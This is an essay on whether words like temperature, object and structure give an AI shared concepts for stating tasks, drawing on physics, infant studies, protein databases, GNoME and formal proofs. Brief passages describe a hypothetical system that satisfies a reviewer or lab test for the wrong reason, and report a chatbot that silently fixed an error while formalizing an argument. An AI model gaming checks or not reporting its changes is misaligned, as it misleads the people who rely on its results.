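Neural networks trained on pendulums and orbits often predicted well even though they mixed together the variables physicists use. Someone stating a task for an AI therefore has to check whether a capable modeler would have the concept behind each word, even for temperature, object and structure, which look safest. Each of these concepts depends partly on the world and partly on something a person has to choose, such as a scale, a level of detail or a relation.

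### Temperature in a settled gas

Temperature in a gas is the standard example of a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell consider an ideal gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any small chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and all chunks give nearly the same estimate, so the temperature is redundant. A cubic millimetre of air, for example, contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, enough in principle to estimate the temperature to better than one part in a hundred million. Because collisions scramble the molecules' motions, someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one, so the temperature also mediates between them.

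This example treats the amount of gas as known. If the density is also unknown, the chunks share that too, and the natural latent contains both quantities. A modeler could then store two mixtures of them, as with the rotating gear's speed and temperature.

When a rigid wall that conducts heat separates two gases, each gas can keep its own density and pressure, but heat flows until they have the same temperature. *Temperature in and out of equilibrium* (Puglisi, Sarracino and Vulpiani, 2017) presents a classic argument that such a common quantity must exist. The argument starts from the zeroth law of thermodynamics, which states that two bodies in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other.

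Take three bodies of gas with pressures P₁, P₂ and P₃ and volumes V₁, V₂ and V₃. If the first and third are in equilibrium, P₁, V₁ and V₃ together determine P₃. If the second and third are in equilibrium, P₂, V₂ and V₃ determine it too. So

f(P₁, V₁, V₃) = g(P₂, V₂, V₃)

By the zeroth law, the first and second bodies are then in equilibrium with each other. Whether they are can't depend on the volume of the third, which need not even be there. V₃ must therefore drop out, which leaves

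φ(P₁, V₁) = ψ(P₂, V₂)

Temperature is a quantity that depends only on a body's own state and is equal for bodies in equilibrium with each other. None of this depends on people, and a system that studied heat flow between different materials would have the same reason to track temperature.

The argument doesn't determine a scale, because the cube of φ would work as well as φ. Heat engines narrow the choice of scale. An ideal engine takes heat Q₁ from a hot reservoir and releases Q₂ to a cold one, and the ratio Q₁/Q₂ doesn't depend on what the engine is made of. In 1854, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined the ratio of two temperatures as this ratio of heats, so only the size of a degree is a matter of convention.

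But Thomson had proposed a different scale in 1848, also independent of any particular substance, on which a unit of heat falling by one degree always yields the same amount of work. According to figures in NYU's lecture slides on *Inventing Temperature*, a reading of 200 on an air thermometer corresponded to about 180 on the 1848 scale, though the two matched at 0 and 100. Both of Thomson's scales put bodies in the same order from cold to hot, but they differ on which temperature is halfway between two others, so anyone writing a specification has to name the scale.

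### When a sample has no single temperature

In a room with a radiator at one end, air near the radiator and air near the window give different temperature estimates, so redundancy fails for the room as a whole. Each small region usually still has its own temperature, but matter further from equilibrium may lack even a local temperature. Puglisi and colleagues note that physicists have no general theory for granular materials such as shaken sand, for turbulence, or for active matter, whose particles propel themselves.

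Equilibrium also depends on how long one waits. *What is Information?* (2016) quotes Richard Feynman's description of it as the state in which "all the fast things have happened, but the slow things have not". Coffee in a good flask stays at one temperature over the next minute, but after a few days it will have cooled to the temperature of the room. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system that changes in random steps. If one part of its state almost certainly survives a given number of steps while the rest gets scrambled, that part is approximately a natural latent between the start and the end. The coffee's heat meets this condition over a minute, but not over a few days.

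Sometimes a sample has two temperatures at once. In a fluorescent lamp, the free electrons are at around 10,000 kelvin while the gas stays close to room temperature, because electrons are so much lighter than atoms that they transfer very little energy in each collision. A request to keep "the temperature of the lamp" below 400 kelvin is therefore ambiguous because the lamp has two temperatures, not because of what people want. Once the request specifies the electrons or the gas, and the time period, physics determines whether it has been met.

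### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that entropy has a human element, an argument he finds in J. Willard Gibbs's work of the 1870s. Temperature is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, so any human element in entropy might carry over to temperature.

When equal amounts of two different gases mix at the same temperature and pressure, entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. When two samples of the same gas mix, entropy doesn't rise. The paradox is that the increase stays at nR ln 2 however similar the two gases are, as long as they differ at all.

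Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. A chemist today who lets A1 and A2 mix sees nothing happen, assigns no increase in entropy, and makes only correct predictions.

A chemist of the next century has a piston made of Whifnium. A2 passes through it and A1 doesn't, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands into the whole container, and the chemist gets work out of the mixing. A second invented element, Whafnium, lets only A1 through, and a piston made of it yields work from A2. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, each piston yields about 864 joules. Together they yield

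W = T × ΔS = 300 × 8.314 × ln 2 ≈ 1,729 joules

The later chemist therefore says that the mixing raises entropy by about 5.8 joules per kelvin, and the earlier chemist says it leaves entropy unchanged, even if every atom follows the same path in both cases. Jaynes thinks both are right. On his account, entropy measures how many microscopic states are compatible with the large-scale variables an experimenter has chosen to observe and control, and the two chemists control different variables. Someone with hidden Whifnium and Whafnium pistons could convince the earlier chemist that the second law of thermodynamics had failed, since heat would seem to turn entirely into work. The later chemist could be fooled the same way, because A2 might be a mixture of two gases.

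Jaynes's view of the classical case seems to be widely shared. Dieks (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality*, reports an apparent consensus that the classical paradox isn't mysterious, because two gases either can or can't be separated in practice. But McGlynn (2025) finds that physicists have largely forgotten Jaynes's own treatment.

Temperature doesn't inherit the problem here. The two chemists' entropies differ by an amount that stays the same whatever the energy of the gas. Adding a constant to a curve doesn't change its slope, so both chemists get the same value for

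1/T = ∂S/∂E

where S is entropy and E is energy. Jaynes's own description agrees with this, since the mixing leaves temperature, pressure and energy unchanged. An overlooked variable affects temperature only if its contribution to entropy changes with energy. The electrons in the lamp are such a case, because they store energy of their own.

Entropy is less subjective than Jaynes's word "anthropomorphic" suggests. Rovelli (2013), in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, accepts that entropy and temperature depend on coarse-graining, which treats many detailed states as one. But he argues that physical interactions select the coarse-graining. If a gas affects a thermometer and a piston only through its energy, volume and pressure, thermodynamics describes what happens to them regardless of what anyone knows or believes.

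Rovelli illustrates this with a box of balls in which the white ones are on the left, the black ones are on the right, and the electrically charged ones are scattered throughout. The box looks orderly to someone who sees the colors and disorderly to a color-blind person with a charge detector. He says both are right, because entropy is a property of the relation between two interacting systems.

*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) gives an example showing that ignorance alone can't determine entropy. Suppose you don't know whether a battery-powered heater in a closed room has been on for the last ten minutes. If entropy just measured your uncertainty, the room's entropy would lie between the values for a hot room and a cold one, but the actual room has one of those two values.

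Quantum physics further weakens the link to the observer's knowledge. Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, show that an observer who can't distinguish two gases can still extract work by mixing them, and for very large numbers of particles can extract as much as one who distinguishes them perfectly. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of the field, traces the effect to how quantum theory counts the states of identical particles.

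Once a specification lists the variables, the entropy of a sample doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Without that list, the word "entropy" is incomplete, just as "distance" is without a starting point.

### From bodily warmth to a number

People could tell warm from cold long before they had a theory of temperature, but their senses often misled them. Metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature because it draws heat from the skin faster. In 1615, Giovanfrancesco Sagredo wrote to Galileo that his instruments showed well water to be colder in winter than in summer, although it felt colder in summer.

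Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists turned this sensation into a measurement. They first needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's slides on the book's first chapter list early candidates, including melting butter, deep caves, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the heat of a healthy body. Even boiling water proved unreliable. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out dissolved air, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists later switched to the temperature of steam, which was steady partly because ordinary air contains dust.

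Thermometers that agreed at two fixed points still disagreed in between, as these readings in NYU's slides on Chang's second chapter show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, scientists seemed to need a thermometer they already trusted. Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem in the 1840s by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made of another read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees.

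This didn't prove that air was correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. Thomson then used his theory to define temperature without favoring any substance, and his experiments with James Joule showed how far real gases departed from that definition. The correction for air at 300°C was only about 0.4 degrees. Later scientists used the uncorrected thermometer to estimate corrections, recalibrated it, and could then repeat the process. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration.

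The history of thermometry is moderately good evidence for convergence. Scientists started with how warm things felt to the skin and some very local standards, yet they ended with a quantity whose definition mentions neither, and they came to trust later standards over sensation. But this is a single history, and the scientists read each other's work and copied each other's instruments. Chang thinks an abstract quantity gets its real values only when someone succeeds in connecting it to physical operations, so he doesn't think the scientists were approaching values that already existed. Even so, a domain-restricted system could learn from their results, because its data would contain readings from thermometers that people had already corrected.

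### What makes something one object

Treating an apple as a rigid body reduces its roughly 10^25 degrees of freedom to twelve: three for position, three for orientation, and six for how these are changing. This works because chemical bonds hold the atoms at nearly fixed distances from one another. If you see one side of an apple move ten centimetres to the left without turning, you know the other side did the same. Information about the apple's motion is therefore nearly redundant across its parts, much as information about temperature is across chunks of gas.

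Babies seem to track objects in this way before they know much about kinds of object. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. They then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Babies tend to look longer at what is new to them, and these babies looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had taken the moving rod to be one thing. They showed no such preference when the rod had stayed still.

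In a 1996 study by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, ten-month-olds watched two different kinds of toy appear one at a time from behind a screen. They did not seem surprised when the screen dropped and only one toy was there, but twelve-month-olds did. So infants seem to have the concept of "one body that moves together" before they have "duck" or "truck". They also treat loose material differently from solid objects. Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Andrea Solimando found that eight-month-olds could keep count of solid objects shaped like piles of sand, but not of piles of real sand.

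Some evidence comes from chicks, which learn to follow whatever they first see after hatching. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara exposed chicks to a partly hidden triangle and found that they later preferred a complete triangle to a broken one. Chicks and babies are both vertebrates with eyes and similar surroundings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a very different learner would be. Human newborns fail the rod test, so people need some months of growth or experience to pass it.

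### Parts, wholes and blurred edges

A system can know that matter comes in bodies and still not know which body a speaker means. Segment Anything, a model Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever a user clicks on in a picture. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, and the pixels don't show which the user meant. Its designers therefore made the model return three outlines per click, since nesting in pictures rarely goes deeper than a whole, a part and a part of that part. In training they counted only the error of the best outline, because a model that has to give one answer tends to average the possibilities into an outline that fits none of them.

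Materials have the same kind of nesting. A point inside a steel bridge belongs to a crystal grain, a bolt, a girder and the bridge. Each of these holds together and is a useful unit for some prediction. "Use as few objects as possible" is therefore a poor instruction until someone says what counts as an object.

A physical criterion can largely determine what counts as an object. Two blocks joined by weak glue move together in a breeze but separate when someone pulls hard, so whether they count as one object or two depends on the force applied. Rovelli goes further and says that something is an object only with respect to another system that interacts with it. The timescale also matters, since a glacier is solid to a climber but flows like a very thick liquid over centuries. A specification could define an object as matter that stays connected under forces up to a stated size for a stated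 time. A system could apply this definition without a model of humans, although a person has to choose the force and time.

Philosophers have worried about where an object ends. Molecules constantly leave an apple's skin, and no exact set of atoms is the best candidate for being the apple. Peter Unger argued in 1980 that this implies either a vast number of overlapping apples or none. The problem is harmless for most engineering. If two modelers disagree about a billion of the apple's 10^25 atoms, their values for its mass differ by about one part in 10^16, far less than any balance can detect. The problem becomes serious when the edge makes up a large part of the object, as with a cloud, a flame or a cluster of thirty atoms.

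Modelers are less likely to agree on how to sort objects into kinds than on how to track them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples but confidently label an apple a toaster after a change to the pixels that people barely notice. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once, and the changes needed to fool them made sense to people. For instance, a picture of an elephant had to become green and spiky before these classifiers labeled it a dinosaur. So two modelers may seem to share a category until someone searches hard for cases they classify differently, and a system that designs new materials does this kind of search.

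### Structure that experts agree on, and structure they don't

"Structure" covers several things, and people agree about some more than others. The positions of atoms in a crystal are the easiest case. Their coordinates depend on the choice of origin and axes, but the distances between atoms don't.

The case for symmetry is nearly as strong. In the 1890s, mathematicians proved that a pattern repeating in three dimensions can have only 230 types of symmetry, or 219 if mirror-image pairs count once. Any modeler that described the lattice of salt concisely would have a reason to use its symmetry. Real crystals are only approximately symmetric, because their atoms vibrate and some are missing, so a program that looks for symmetry must allow for small deviations. In 1982, Dan Shechtman found an alloy whose atoms formed a highly ordered pattern that never repeated. Ten years later, crystallographers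 replaced the definition of "crystal" based on repetition with one based on how a solid scatters X-rays and similar beams.

Proteins are much harder to divide. Biologists describe large proteins as made of domains, sections that fold compactly and often recur in different proteins. Two databases, SCOP and CATH, classify domains from largely the same experimentally measured structures. SCOP's curators relied heavily on expert judgment about common ancestry, while CATH's combined automatic comparison of shapes with manual checking. Someone judging by shape might count two compact halves of a chain as two domains, while someone judging by ancestry might count them as one if evolution has always kept them together.

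The databases' totals from around 2010 were fairly close for folds and further apart for superfamilies, which group domains thought to share an ancestor:

| | Domains | Folds | Superfamilies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOP 1.75 | 110,800 | 1,195 | 1,962 |
| CATH 3.3 | 128,688 | 1,233 | 2,386 |

The totals alone can't measure disagreement, because the two releases didn't cover exactly the same proteins and because databases with similar totals could still group domains very differently. Gergely Csaba, Fabian Birzele and Ralf Zimmer compared the databases domain by domain in 2009. They found large differences in where domains begin and end, and in how domains are grouped at every level of the two hierarchies.

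Both teams had the atoms in the right place but differed about which regularities a division should capture, as one would expect from Franklin-Hall's account. A request to "redesign one domain and leave the others alone" could therefore refer to different atoms depending on the database. The request could instead list the atoms or give an explicit rule for drawing boundaries. SCOP would be hard to replace with such a rule, because some of its boundaries came from an experienced biologist's judgment about the structure.

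### Newman's objection

The word "structure" has a deeper problem when a description contains only structure. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we can learn only the structure of the world outside our minds from physics, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that a description of structure alone gives almost no information.

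In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. A spoon, the Moon and a grain of salt form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible relations among them. Six of these put the three things in order. This holds for any three things, so saying that some relation puts them in order conveys only that there are at least three of them. The same reasoning works for any pattern, however complicated. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

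This objection directly affects task specifications. Suppose someone requests a material whose atoms stand in some relation to one another that has the same structure as the bonds in a diamond. A lump of soot with as many atoms as the diamond would qualify. We can pair each soot atom with a diamond atom and call two soot atoms "related" whenever their partners are bonded. This relation is artificial, but the request doesn't exclude it.

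One solution is to allow only natural relations, in something like David Lewis's sense, but then the system and the task-giver have to agree on which relations are natural. Naming the relation is simpler. For example, a request for carbon in which each atom is bonded to four others, 0.154 nanometres away and at equal angles, rules out soot. This specification relies on the concepts of bond, distance and angle, so it is only as convergent as they are.

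Natural latents avoid Newman's objection for a similar reason. Two modelers' latents match because both explain the same two parts of the world, not merely because their internal patterns have the same shape.

### A verdict on each word

Temperature has the strongest case of the three. A modeler that studies how heat moves between bodies almost has to track temperature, at least for ordinary matter near equilibrium, and Jaynes's argument about entropy doesn't undermine this. I would be much less confident in a specification that applied the word "temperature" to shaken sand or a swarm of bacteria.

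 Nobody has yet settled what it means there.

Capable modelers would converge on modeling matter as objects, at least if they deal with solid matter at scales where bonds hold it together. They would agree much less on how to count objects or which one is being pointed to, because matter holds together at several levels at once. A specification that uses "object" has to state the relevant forces and timescales, or identify the body in some other way.

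"Structure" is too broad a term to use on its own, because almost anything counts as structure. Interatomic distances and crystal symmetry are good candidates for a shared vocabulary, but protein domains depend on which regularities a biologist wants to capture. A task-giver should therefore name the particular relation they mean.

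## Which worthwhile tasks can be stated in convergent terms alone?

A specification can use "temperature", "object" or "structure" once a person has fixed a scale, a force or a relation, respectively. Likewise, a system without models of humans could use each task specification below to tell success from failure, as long as somebody first supplies what is in the last column.

| Task | Specification | Convergent terms | What people supply |
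|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Write a proof of this formal statement that this checking program accepts, with no gaps and no added axioms | Proof, statement, axiom | The statement and the program |
| Predict a protein's shape | For this sequence of amino acids, in water at 310 kelvin and pH 7.4, give each atom's average position to within 0.1 nanometres | Sequence, amino acid, atom, position, temperature, acidity | The sequence, the conditions and the permitted error |
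| Hold a plasma | For two seconds, keep the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres of this curve and its current between 115 and 125 kiloamperes, with each numbered coil below its current limit | Plasma, edge, current, distance, time | The curve, the figures and the list of coils |
| Find a superconductor | Find a solid that has no electrical resistance and expels a weak magnetic field at 300 kelvin and 101,325 pascals | Solid, resistance, magnetic field, temperature, pressure | The figures |
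| Build atom by atom | Build a body in which every atom is of the listed element and has an average position within 0.02 nanometres of the listed one | Body, atom, element, position | The list and the permitted error |

"Coil" and "checking program" are the only terms here that name human artifacts. A developer can replace "coil" with an output channel number and supply the checking program as code.

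### Proteins, plasmas and single atoms

The protein task requires only coordinates, so it can be stated without resolving the dispute over where one domain ends and the next begins, or saying what the protein is good for. "Position" has to be defined carefully, because proteins flex and some stretches never settle into one shape. The specification therefore uses an average under stated conditions. The conditions in the table are roughly those of human blood, and a protein from a hot-spring bacterium would need different ones.

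DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how valuable a task like this can be. In a 2020 contest, teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was about 0.1 nanometres. DeepMind later released predictions for some 200 million proteins. In effect, though, its developers had specified a different task, which was to match structures that laboratories had measured. Many of those measurements come from crystals at around 100 kelvin, far colder than any living body. This mismatch may matter to a biologist, but it is physical, and describing or correcting it doesn't require a model of people.

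In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a neural network had controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot gas. Engineers specified target shapes and currents for the plasma, and the network held several configurations, including one with two separate plasmas at once. Physicists can define the plasma's edge exactly, as the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself.

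The engineers also wanted to avoid damaging the machine. "Damage" depends on what somebody needs the machine for, so the specification in the table limits the current in each coil instead. Such a limit is a physical stand-in, a measurable condition that replaces an interest-relative term. It protects the machine only from failures the engineers thought of. If they forget to limit the heat reaching the wall, the controller can meet the specification even if the wall melts.

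Atomically precise manufacturing is much further off. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. At one atom per second, placing a gram of carbon would take more than 10^15 years, so a practical machine would have to place enormous numbers of atoms at once. It would also make mistakes, and one misplaced atom in a billion still leaves about 5 × 10^13 of them in that gram. A realistic specification therefore needs a permitted defect rate as well as a list of positions. All of this can be stated in terms of physics, but it describes only the finished product and doesn't limit how the system gets its raw materials or what else it leaves behind.

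### The superconductor in full

An engineer might ask for "a room-temperature superconductor we can use". "Room" and "use" both depend on people. A longer version of the specification in the table does without them: find a solid that, at 300 kelvin and 101,325 pascals,

- carries a current around a closed ring with a loss of less than a thousandth per year,
- pushes out most of a one-millitesla magnetic field that was present before the material entered this state, and
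- stays in this state for at least ten years.

"Solid" is safe here because the specification gives the temperature, the pressure and a period of years, although a careful writer would add a force that the sample must withstand. Current, magnetic field and loss are quantities that any capable modeler of electricity would need. "Superconductor" would probably be safe too. When a material starts to superconduct, its resistance disappears, it expels magnetic fields and its heat capacity jumps. Even a physicist with no interest in power lines would notice these changes happening together.

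Writing out the conditions also guards against false positives. In 2023, a South Korean team announced that a lead-based compound called LK-99 superconducted at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. Its resistance fell sharply at a little over 100°C, and a small piece partly levitated above a magnet. Other laboratories traced the fall in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity that changes its structure at about that temperature, and attributed the levitation to ordinary magnetism. LK-99 would have met a specification that required only a sharp fall in resistance. That specification could be fixed by adding physical conditions, without a better understanding of human wishes.

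The two numbers make the task hard and worth doing. Some mercury-based copper oxides superconduct at ordinary pressure, but only up to about 133 kelvin. Lanthanum hydride superconducts at around 250 kelvin, but under roughly 1.7 million atmospheres. On Saturn's moon Titan, where the surface is at about 94 kelvin and 1.5 atmospheres, the mercury compounds would count as room-temperature superconductors. On Venus, where the surface is at about 735 kelvin, a material that stopped superconducting just above 300 kelvin would not work outdoors. The materials follow the same physics on Earth, Titan and Venus, but the reasons for wanting one depend on where it would be used.

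The specification omits much that an engineer would care about. For example, copper oxides are brittle and so hard to form into wire, and mercury is poisonous. The engineer can add figures for how far the material must bend and how much current it must carry per square centimetre. "Cheap" is harder to specify because prices depend on what other people want, but a limit on rare elements covers part of it.

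### What the numbers give away

Even this specification reveals something about the people who wrote it, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned. The information is in the numbers, and we can roughly estimate how much there is.

Suppose a system initially assumes that a request could name any temperature from 1 to 10,000 kelvin and any pressure from a millionth of an atmosphere to a million atmospheres. In steps of 10%, that allows about 97 temperatures and 290 pressures, or about 28,000 combinations. Learning which one the requester chose gives the system log₂ 28,000 ≈ 15 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so three short words carry about as much information.

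A capable system could still infer something about the requester from 15 bits. Water is liquid at 300 kelvin and one atmosphere, so a system that knew only chemistry might guess that the requester depends on liquid water. From the request for a current without losses, it might also guess that the requester moves electricity around and finds cooling expensive, and from the round figure of 300, that the requester counts in tens. But Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry was that a system would please a reviewer with a bad design, and none of these guesses would help it do that.

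Information about how people will check the answer is more dangerous. If the specification had described one laboratory's resistance test, a system with no knowledge of human psychology could easily have searched through millions of candidates and found something like LK-99, which passes for the wrong reason. A task-giver should therefore specify the physical condition and, where possible, leave out the details of the test.

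Convergent terms can also reveal information about humans when combined. Kumar and Garrabrant doubted that anyone could specify their mass transit system without modeling humans, because humans would use it. An engineer could try, with figures for step height, door width, the longest walk to a station and the longest wait. Each term would be convergent, but together the figures would describe a body of a certain size that tires after a kilometre or two and dislikes waiting, which is already a crude human model. So a developer who wants to keep information about people out of a system has to check how many figures the task includes, as well as whether each term is convergent.

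For some tasks, the developer can reveal less by requesting more results than they need. A materials scientist could ask for the transition temperature of every compound in some large class at many different pressures, without naming 300 kelvin, and then look for the useful ones in private. This takes far more computation, and a person then chooses the worthwhile material when reading the results instead of when writing the specification.

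### Nearly 400,000 crystals

In GNoME, a DeepMind project published in 2023, researchers used neural networks to look for stable inorganic crystals without asking what anyone would do with them.

A crystal counts as stable in this search if its atoms have less energy than they would in any mixture of competing crystals. Suppose elements A and B each have zero energy in pure form, and the known compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −0.5 electronvolts per atom, so A₃B is stable only if its energy is below that. Energy, atom and composition are convergent terms, and people only need to supply the list of competing crystals.

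DeepMind's researchers reported 2.2 million structures that were more stable than previously known competitors, and listed nearly 400,000 of them as stable. They called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) checked that claim against 384,870 database entries. They proposed that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful, and found little evidence of entries that were all three.

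Their doubts about credibility mainly concern temperature. GNoME relied on energy calculations that effectively assume absolute zero, where entropy doesn't matter. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium ions on separate sites. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so real samples would almost certainly mix them at random. The reason is the entropy of mixing, which Jaynes's two chemists disagreed about. At 1,200 kelvin, a plausible temperature for making such a compound, random mixing lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2, or about 0.07 electronvolts per metal ion (k is Boltzmann's constant). Putting such similar ions on separate sites probably lowers the energy by much less.

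This artificial sorting gives the predicted crystals too little symmetry. The four most common symmetry types in the database, which account for about 34% of entries, all lack a centre of inversion. Only one of the 24 most common types in a standard database of known crystals lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. A specification could require stability at 1,200 kelvin instead of at absolute zero and still use only convergent terms, although the calculations would require much more computation.

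Whether a crystal counts as new depends partly on human judgment. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for every one, usually with higher symmetry. Chemists have to decide how much a crystal must differ from known ones to be more than "a trivial extension". Once they have, a developer can give the system that rule and the database of known crystals, and the system can apply the rule.

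GNoME is weakest on usefulness. Its database contains 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, which are radioactive and barely obtainable; a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 are compounds of technetium, neptunium and plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the entries. A list of forbidden elements would remove them, but it wouldn't make the other entries useful. In Cheetham and Seshadri's view, a compound becomes a material only when it shows some function, so the search had produced no new materials. Their definition makes "material" an interest-relative term, and the GNoME specification contained no substitute for it.

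They did not object to the general method. They found the overall compositions credible, called some of the predictions impressive, and expected the list to contain a few strikingly new compounds.

DeepMind stood by its claims. In a talk, Aykol (2024), one of the GNoME researchers, reported that 736 of the predicted structures already existed as laboratory samples. This figure, about 0.2% of the list, supports the predictions of stability more than the claim that GNoME sped up discovery, since laboratories can make a predicted crystal without having seen the prediction. Aykol's other example, an outside team that had used GNoME's predicted stabilities to help make new chlorides, is better evidence of usefulness to chemists. Chemistry World reported that a robotic laboratory, described in work published alongside GNoME, had both discovered and made inorganic compounds. Leeman and colleagues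 then criticized that work for the same neglect of disorder.

### Precise statements of the wrong problem

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because a program can check the answer. A mathematician can write a statement in the programming language Lean, whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows. A system could write such a proof without knowing anything about people. But somebody still has to choose the right problem and translate it into code.

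In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 on its own. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of several given whole numbers, with each power of each number used at most once. The given numbers must all be at least 3, and when 1 is subtracted from each, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

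If 1 counts as a power of each number, the proof is short. It starts by listing all the powers in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Brown's criterion guarantees that every whole number is a sum of entries if the list starts with 1 and each later entry N is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. For a base d, the powers smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least N − 1, so the list meets the criterion.

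The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three coauthors, doesn't allow the smallest powers, so this argument fails. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when he restated the problem.

Aristotle had therefore proved an accurate translation of the problem as written, but Erdős may have meant a harder one. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed that Erdős had asked the easy version in two collections in 1997. Bloom thought that Erdős might have miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. Erdős and his coauthors hadn't mentioned the easy argument in 1996, which is weak evidence that they had missed it. No check inside Lean could have caught any slip in a sentence that a human wrote nearly thirty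 years earlier.

Some problems can't yet be stated formally. Kevin Buzzard pointed out in the same discussion that Lean's main library at the time defined neither of the two quantities that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates. Requiring automatic checks also affects which problems people choose. The research institute Epoch AI looked for unsolved problems whose solutions a program could verify, and its *FrontierMath* reports that the first set leaned toward combinatorics and number theory as a result.

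A formal proof can also establish the intended theorem without showing that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof.

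They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For one estimate, the written proof needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version assumes five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the formal task succeeded, but the Lean code didn't do the separate task of checking that the paper is correct.

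Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve for every case. That limit applies to translating every possible text, and an expert can still check one short statement. Recent results are encouraging. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's May 2026 attempt to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors, but that in September experts accepted Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a swarm of AI agents produced in 11 days. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and said it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

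### A theorem worth having

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, a published success rate of about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems with Lean code, about a third of the 372.

The formal proofs matter because the informal ones can be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

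A theorem can have a perfect proof and still not be worth having. A program could go on forever proving what particular pairs of large numbers add up to, and every statement would be precise, true and useless. Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's number theory manuscripts, and only seven seemed relevant to him, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Just one had a Lean proof. Other mathematicians were delighted. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have instantly won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

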